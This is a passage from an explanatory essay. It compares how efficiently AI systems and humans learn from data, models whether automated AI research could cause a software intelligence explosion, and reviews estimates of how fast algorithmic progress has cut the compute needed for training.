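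Patel answers that models keep needing a lot of data after pretraining. Labs pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, even for polishing Word documents. Someone who already knows how to program does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In RL, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

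Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different kinds of learning. Examples in a prompt change what the model computes during that session, but not its parameters. To learn a skill permanently, the model needs further training, which takes many examples. A person's brain does both at once. Sutskever therefore imagines superintelligence as something like a very able 15-year-old who starts out knowing little and learns each job by doing it.

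### Training models on a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests how well present methods work with about as much language as a child receives. Since 2023 it has invited researchers to train language models from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) says the challenge aims to find training methods that need less data and to build models that help scientists study how children acquire language. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules allow ten passes through the text and set no limit on compute.

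The tests are narrow compared with what a 13-year-old can do. In one, the model has to pick the grammatical sentence from two similar ones. Others test it on the properties of everyday things or on keeping track of objects as they move around in a story.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on the first round, states that the most consistent gains came from changes to architectures and training objectives, and from better preparation of the text. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easy material before hard material, but it brought a significant improvement in only one case. In 2025 a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, won the smaller track's language tasks. The choice of words to hide changed as training went on. Other strong entries combined hidden-word prediction with ordinary next-word prediction.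 The 2026 edition adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, as Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*.

The BabyLM challenge has produced better ways to train models on 100 million words, but no entry comes near a teenager's general competence. Gwern nevertheless counts BabyLM among the fair comparisons in which networks learn from small data roughly as well as people do. That seems reasonable for grammar but premature for broader abilities.

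The comparison is also unequal in compute, this time in the child's favour. A model with 100 million parameters that reads 100 million words ten times performs about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does that many in 13 minutes, and about half a million times as many by age 13. More compute seems to help. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training compute and performance, even though every team had the same small amount of text. BabyLM results therefore can't show what present methods would achieve with a child's data and a child's compute.

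### Whether more compute can replace the data

Larger models learn more from each token. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes humans' ability to learn from little data partly to the brain's size, comparing its roughly 150 trillion synapses with the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

On the Chinchilla curve, the brain's larger size cannot explain much of the human advantage in data efficiency. Patel calculates that if a developer starts with the best balance of parameters and data, even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed for the same loss only by a factor of about ten. With the revised constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the factor is about seven. The human advantage is closer to 100,000, so Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. However, the Chinchilla curve comes from much smaller models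 that read their data about once, and nobody has checked it near the brain's combination of enormous size and little text. Gwern proposes testing that combination by training models with trillions of parameters on small, carefully chosen datasets, with unusually large adjustments at each step. The hope, which Gwern presents as speculation, is that the models would stop memorizing and start to generalize.

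Model-based reinforcement learning has better evidence behind it. The learner builds a model of its environment and practises inside it, so a little real experience supports a lot of simulated experience. One such system, EfficientZero V2, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. Its average score was well above the human baseline, and it beat that baseline on 15 of the games. It did badly on some games that need patient exploration, scoring 100 on one where people score about 70,000. Language models do not yet train this way, except in narrow cases such as simulated conversations with users.

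Byrnes objects that imagined practice is still practice. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, played 40 million games in training. If most of these had taken place inside a learned model, AlphaZero would have needed far fewer real games, but Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learned. He thinks people rehearse far less than this, and that they stop paying attention to their surroundings when they do. His objection matters little to an engineer who is short of data, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes a new method will reduce the need for compute, because imagined practice increases that need.

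### Byrnes's case for a much cheaper algorithm

Byrnes expects a new method to need far less data and compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and developers make up for with huge amounts of compute and engineering. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Humans invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, which is specified by a small genome. Language models, by contrast, get most of their power from imitating human text. Byrnes points to deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, and argues that a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not do the same.

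He guesses that the new algorithm could reach human level from scratch on something like one consumer gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new algorithm would need about 2 × 10²². He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, and that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much their developers add to them.

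Byrnes's estimate depends less on children's vocabulary than readers often assume. He has said that he relies mainly on his view of which computations the brain performs, and that sample efficiency is secondary. His figure of 2 × 10²² operations, spread over thirty years, comes to about 2 × 10¹³ a second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The brain could need that little computation, but Carlsmith's central estimate is fifty times higher. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times the compute that the best consumer GPU can provide. Sutskever, who shares much of Byrnes's diagnosis, says that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make a replacement harder to build.

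A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that a new kind of algorithm may come but doubts that it would need little compute at first. Developers would start with an inefficient version, perhaps one that needs 1,000 times the brain's compute, and run it on existing data centers. They would probably combine it with language models, since imitating good examples helps nearly any learner. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. This order of events seems more likely. The methods behind today's language models also have a simple core, which the commenter thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, yet developers took years to make them work well.

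Byrnes's explanation for why nobody has found the algorithm yet is that important ideas can go undiscovered for a long time even when the rewards are large. In 2025 he gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was then unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a hard problem can have a simple answer, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find. He does not expect language models to find the algorithm by themselves, and thinks they will help only as other research tools do, such as software libraries.

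Patel is very impressed by people's ability to learn from little data, but doubts that labs need to match it before AI becomes very useful. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer would never be worth training, but a model can do that reading once and then use the skill in billions of sessions. This works best for common tasks, which labs can prepare for in advance, and less well for jobs where new problems keep coming up. For those jobs, Patel says labs plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how models can learn from less data.

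## The view that automated research will lower the need

The argument for automating AI research first is old. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

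The version now discussed most does not depend on new chips. AI systems improve AI software, the better software lets the same hardware run more or better AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again. If this loop keeps accelerating progress with a roughly fixed stock of chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. Software here includes training data and learning methods, so the need for human-written text could fall along with the need for compute. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case at length in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

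### A research staff of millions

Eth and Davidson start from the point at which AI can do every AI research task that a person could do remotely. A lab would then have far more researchers than it has today, because training a model takes much more compute than running it.

A cluster that trains a model on 40 trillion tokens in 100 days processes about 4.6 million tokens a second. Running the finished model takes a third as many operations per token, so by that count the cluster could run 1.4 million copies, each producing ten tokens a second. The real number would be lower because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Eth and Davidson estimated hundreds of thousands of copies for the leading models of early 2025 and expected many millions within a few years.

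Each copy of an AI system may do much less work than a human researcher. The first systems that can do the whole job might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson don't expect this to last, because the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls quickly. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, and guess that the extra AI researchers would shorten this to a month or two.

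### When the loop speeds up

The new researchers would soon make the easiest discoveries, and later discoveries would take more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate the problem with a single AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18, the four AIs need 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, those doublings take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but the number of AIs doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles.

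The general model needs two quantities. A is the level of software, measured by how many equally good AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. (An improvement in ability counts as a doubling of A if it helps research as much as having twice as many copies would.) R is all the research done so far. The returns to research, r, is the number of times A doubles when R doubles, so in suitable units:

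A = R^r

To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the amount of research done per month is proportional to A, which is twice as high as it was during the previous doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra workforce gives:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

For r = 2 the factor is about 0.71, so progress accelerates. For r = 0.5 it is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. At exactly r = 1, growth is exponential and steady. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the model gives these times:

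| r | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 480 days | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 98 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | the same time | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 days | 188 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 7.5 days | 99 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 4.7 days | 80 days |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period (102 days for r = 2). Real software cannot improve without limit, so r must eventually fall below 1 and reach zero at the limit. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that limit is only slightly above the first systems that can automate research.

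A value of r below 1 still allows a burst of progress. With r = 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware together. Progress is much slower in the following years.

### Measuring the returns to research

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

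Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this idea to several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. For each of the other kinds of software, it had only a single average rate of improvement, and it measured effort by how many people had written relevant papers. The table adds comparisons from outside software, including a figure for AI chips that Eth and Davidson take from Davidson's earlier work.

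| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess (Stockfish) | computing time for a given strength of play | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | efficiency of the solving programs | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | training compute for a given accuracy | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | data for a given score | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (logic puzzles) | efficiency of the solving programs | 3.5 |
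| AI chips, 2006–2022 | computing power per dollar | about 5 |
| US economy | overall productivity | 0.25 to 0.32 |

These estimates of r are very uncertain. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so r could be above 1, and the range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data. Eth and Davidson prefer image recognition because, like language models, it relies on deep learning, whereas the chess algorithms in the study did not. Both preferences are reasonable, but the chess estimate is below 1 and the image recognition estimate is above it. Epoch AI concluded that progress could accelerate through software alone, but that the evidence for this was not strong.

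Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models using two measures of research effort. When they counted published papers, the whole 90% range for r lay above 1. They also used OpenAI's inputs since late 2022, a period when its yearly spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. Assuming software progress of threefold a year, they got an r of about 0.96.

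Neither measure captures all the research that went into language models. A count of language papers leaves out work on computer vision, which was largely the source of residual connections, a standard component of language models. OpenAI's payroll leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the labs, so including it would raise r.

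Several of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The threshold of r = 1 applies to how many AI researchers a set of chips can run, but the image recognition estimate measures training efficiency and the reinforcement learning estimate measures data efficiency. Economists designed this kind of model for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts almost instant progress after a large, sudden increase in AI researchers, ignoring the time experiments take.

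The estimate of r for language models also depends on how fast software has improved. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho now favours about tenfold a year, while earlier work assumed threefold. That is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6, so with the same research effort r would rise from 0.96 to about 2. Ho describes the correction as several-fold, which is more than this formula gives. He also thinks progress may have sped up only recently. If so, a lab's latest rate of improvement should not be divided by the growth in effort from earlier years.

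AI companies hold better data. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the case for making those data public.

### How fast it could go

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based a forecast on the argument by running a simulation many times, each time drawing a value for each uncertain quantity from a range.

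They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because better training makes AI systems more capable as well as more numerous. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements after pretraining, then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 because each larger generation of hardware has brought new easy discoveries, and those would stop too. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns should get worse as software approaches its limits. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

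A median of 1.2 is close enough to the threshold for one judgement to matter. For example, the doubling is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. The same chain of adjustments ends at about 1.0 with the lower factor and 1.5 with the higher one.

Davidson and Houlden next estimate how much faster software progress would become as soon as AI took over the research. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This gives 900 times as much labour, but they expect a much smaller speed-up in progress. Surveys of AI researchers implied a speed-up of between 10 and 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. They chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already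 have made some of the easier discoveries.

They also allow for researchers getting in each other's way and for limited experiment compute. In their central case, twice as much labour makes progress only 1.23 times as fast. This changes the formula for successive doublings to:

time for the next doubling = 2^(p(1/r − 1)) × time for the last one, with p = 0.3

When r is 1.2, each doubling then takes 97% as long as the one before, compared with 89% in the simple model. The final assumption is that software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before it reaches its limits.

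Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They put the chance of three years of progress within four months at about 40%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which they attribute half to software and half to hardware, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years of software progress. That would multiply effective compute by about 1,000 without any new chips.

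Davidson and Houlden estimate what a lab could achieve with the same training compute. They think there may be much less room to cut the compute needed for a fixed capability, so it doesn't follow that today's best model could soon be trained with a thousandth of the compute.

The initial speed-up accounts for most of the central forecast. If software progress ran at a constant eight times its usual pace for a year, a lab would get eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. With every quantity at its median, the pace in the model rises by only about a sixth before the approaching limits slow it down. Even with r = 0.8, the same initial speed-up would produce about 2.4 years of overall progress in the first year if the limits were far off. Much of the forecast could therefore hold even if r is not above 1, provided the eightfold speed-up happens.

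The chance of ten years' progress in one year depends much more on the feedback loop. Progress that fast requires the limits to be far away and r to stay high until software gets close to them. Davidson agreed, in reply to comments on the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, that the range for the limits should be much wider, which would make extreme outcomes more likely.

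Ho is more sceptical, mainly because some algorithms help only in large training runs. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Davidson and Houlden would count that as five years of overall progress, and their probability for it must be between 20% and 60%.

### What the case depends on

The feedback loop works only if several things are true, and each of them could turn out to be false.

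- **AI systems can do the whole job.** While some tasks still need people, those tasks limit the pace. People could concentrate on them, however. As Eth and Davidson point out, if AI did 95% of the work, the remaining 5% would get about 20 times as much human effort as before.
- **More thinking brings more progress on the same chips.** By Ho and Whitfill's calculation, fixed experiment compute could cut r to a third, which would put all their estimates below 1. Eth and Davidson reply that better software makes experiments cheaper and that AI researchers would design and choose them better.
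- **Better software makes better researchers.** Most models of the explosion count copies, but endless copies of GPT-2 would discover very little. Gains in training efficiency have to turn into greater ability at research.
- **Returns stay high for long enough.** Even if r is above 1 today, it may have fallen below 1 by the time AI can do all the research.
- **New models get enough data, and labs can train them quickly.** Davidson thinks data shortages would not stop an explosion. To allow for training time, Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which labs use part of each gain to shorten training, halving its length whenever the pace of progress doubles. The results hardly changed.
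- **Nobody slows the process down.** The forecast leaves out any pauses for people to understand new developments, check that they are safe or assess the legal risks. A lab that insisted on understanding each new method before using it would give up some of the speed.

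## How fast the need for compute has fallen, and why

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion start from an estimate of how fast software is already improving. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year, and much of the measured gain may not come from new algorithms.

### Two ways of measuring software progress

One way to measure how fast the need for compute has fallen is to track the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Researchers choose a benchmark score, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through those models. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about fortyfold a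 year.

The measured fall in compute depends heavily on which score researchers choose. Erdil and Besiroglu tried several for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). At 60% accuracy, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, a threefold fall each year. At 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year. Comparing only two or three language models released close together is also unreliable and can give similarly absurd rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which works out to a fall of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year.

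The other way is to fit one formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

L = A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. They left out the irreducible loss E because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate *a* + *b*. They fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95%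 interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

Text prediction misses most of what models gain after pretraining, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single score. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the capability score that Epoch AI publishes. They then assumed that

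capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where *k* is how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k* they needed models of different sizes that shared one recipe. Only three families had enough data, all made by Meta, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

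That number is uncertain because it is based on only twelve models. The factor is 4 if *k* comes from the Llama 2 family alone, and 20 if it comes from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

### The estimates and what they cover

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, models of 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) |
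| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability, mostly from pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across the three families |
| Scher, 2025 | Benchmark capability, models of 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 |
| Ho's judgement, February 2026 | All training, including RL | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

In an estimate that Ho lists in Epoch AI's newsletter, Aaron Scher fitted a line at each of several capability levels to measure how fast the compute needed to reach it was falling. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by how much Scher trusted the result at each level was close to 60-fold. Much of the difference comes from one level, where the compute needed seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25-fold.

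A critic suggested that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had produced the result. Scher removed both and got 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but their own forecast for the next year implied a fall of about 13-fold.

Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can reach a capability after someone has first shown it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because latecomers can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match, while a lab trying to surpass every existing model has no better model to train on. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on the rate of progress at the frontier, which Scher's rates probably overstate.

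Ho, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reached the figure of 10 by weighing all this evidence. He described it as a best guess that might change from day to day.

### Why the estimates could be far off

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. They know even less about the compute used for RL. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so few scores span a long period. Developers also prepare their models for popular benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Ho thinks this should only slightly lower estimates of how fast the need for compute has fallen, since models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

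The most serious objection is statistical, because the 2024 formula assumes that every lab had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some labs have better methods than others, and that labs decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. Suppose one lab can build a leading model from a modest dataset, while a rival with worse methods needs a huge one to keep up. Someone comparing the two models would conclude that extra data helps very little. The formula would then attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time.

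With data as the only input, Whitfill writes the model in logarithms as:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × Y − βε

Here ε is a lab's own advantage over its contemporaries, which the 2024 study could not observe. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so an estimate of β that is too low makes progress look too fast. Experiments that hold the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Taken at face value, the study's estimate of the growth rate was about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the 2.7-fold yearly gain would shrink to about 12% a year.

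Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also go the other way, since labs with the best methods may also have the biggest datasets. In a simulation where efficiency actually grew by 45% a year, the usual method gave an estimate of 93% when labs with better methods tended to use less data, and 16.5% when they tended to use more. Ho thinks the objection could be devastating to the 2024 result.

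*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability. It also estimates that improvements shared across the industry cut the need for compute by only 7.5-fold over the period studied, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold.

A reader of Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that DeepMind's oversized Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of their compute. Judging by these models alone, software became less efficient over those two years.

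A simpler check is to compare two models of different ages that used about the same compute. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates that the difference corresponds to a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. One pair of models isn't enough to establish the rate, but this comparison avoids Whitfill's problem because the models used similar compute and come from the same company.

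### Gains that grow with scale

A 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Part of the explanation may be scale-dependent improvements, which raise compute efficiency more when training compute is larger.

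In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to look for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a total they took from the 2024 estimate. They started with the LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Its successor, the Transformer, is the kind used today and lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

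They first compared small models. A modern Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. When they changed four of its components back to versions from around 2017, it was still 4.7 times as efficient, so those four refinements contributed a factor of only about 1.3. No single innovation they tested improved efficiency by a factor of 4. Published estimates for innovations they did not test added less than another factor of 10. Altogether, they could explain an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold at this scale.

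They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, with the largest Transformer at 29 million parameters. By about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the Transformer's advantage had grown from 6.3-fold to 26-fold. The reducible loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the LSTM compute needed to match a Transformer, and dividing by the Transformer's own compute gives:

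compute efficiency gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

The gain therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer with older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so the later refinements helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla correction, which meant training models with fewer parameters on more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that it reduced the compute needed by nearly a factor of 10 at the scale of recent large models.

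They extended their curves to about 10²³ FLOP and got a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the early Transformer accounted for 846-fold and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10-fold. Since these factors multiply, the fair way to compare their shares is by logarithms, which attribute 91% of the gain to the two changes. For the shorter period up to 2023, they calculated a total of 6,930-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. A November 2026 revision includes a lower total of 3,360-fold.

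The exact totals are very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the Transformer experiments at about 10¹⁸, so the totals depend on extrapolating the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can put the total for 2023 as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning, since few people have studied how to scale one up. However, the same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every version of the calculation.

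Scale-dependence also makes the yearly rate ambiguous, because the rate depends on which older model is used for comparison. Byrnes imagines a field that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with size, a researcher who compares each new model with an LSTM will report a tenfold gain over those years, although the algorithms haven't improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a similar case, in which the gain of one series of models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but does not grow when measured against ordinary Transformers.

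It's not clear how much this distorted the 2024 estimate. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that the estimate's data include models from different years with similar compute. If the later models were no better, fitting the formula to the data should have shown no progress. But compute and release date rose together so closely in those data that their effects could be separated only roughly.

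The yearly rate also depends on the size of the training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites rates of about 1.5-fold for small runs and 2.5-fold for frontier runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this pattern as moderate evidence that attempts to restrain algorithmic progress would fail without limits on compute. The pattern also makes r harder to estimate, because some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger training runs.

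### Gains from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so they could not measure what better data contributed. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mainly to Qwen3's training data, which include large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages and might well know more about subjects that benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure forum posts.

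Spending supports this view. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, passed $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for training models with RL. Millidge proposed testing the idea by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute, and expected the datasets to make more difference than the designs.

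Patel and Han essentially ran that experiment when they compared yearly recipes and datasets. A recipe covers the architecture, the rule for adjusting the parameters and other settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb. The makers of Ultra-FineWeb started from the whole web and trained a program to recognize the text that would improve a model most.

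They trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different text. These scores are noisy, so they repeated training runs with different random starting points. The factors of 12 for data and 3.7 for recipes come from the largest of these runs. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together, the two gains multiply to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

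The balance between the quality and quantity of text may be different for large models, as Patel and Han explain. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. A large model has spare capacity and may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer has to repeat it many times. This would affect frontier developers most, because they train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

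Patel and Han also think the factor of 3.7 undervalues work on models. In very large training runs, the adjustments to the parameters can grow out of control, memory can run out, and communication between chips can slow training. Much research on architectures goes into removing these obstacles. It lets developers use more compute than they otherwise could, though it doesn't make a small model much more efficient.

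Two differences help reconcile these results with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, so it excludes the largest algorithmic gain. They also measured benchmark scores, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed kind of text. Training on mathematics and textbooks instead of random web pages can greatly improve a model's exam results without making it much better at predicting random web pages.

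Some readers missed this difference and concluded that better data could have contributed at most a factor of about 3, because Gundlach and colleagues had explained the rest of the 22,000-fold gain. One of the coauthors replied that the paper makes no such claim, since it deals only with loss and not with improvements in capability generally. The paper also stops in mid-2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and other recent changes.

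Byrnes divides the improvements into five groups:

- **The core learning algorithm.** Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses that this has brought less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Methods for handling longer texts.** Byrnes thinks these matter a lot but cannot put a number on them.
- **Engineering for particular hardware.** This saves money but has a ceiling, because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity.
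- **Better data.** This includes work by human experts and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.
- **New kinds of training and use.** RL and the ability to handle images belong here, and Byrnes does not think a single efficiency figure can capture them.

Byrnes checked this picture against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, so by this rough guess that number fell 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

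Critics of the essay list more than a dozen techniques in DeepSeek-V3 and other recent models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. One technique, a newer rule for adjusting parameters called Muon, may by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 2. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for core algorithms to a factor of 10, but he cautions that he has never trained a language model.

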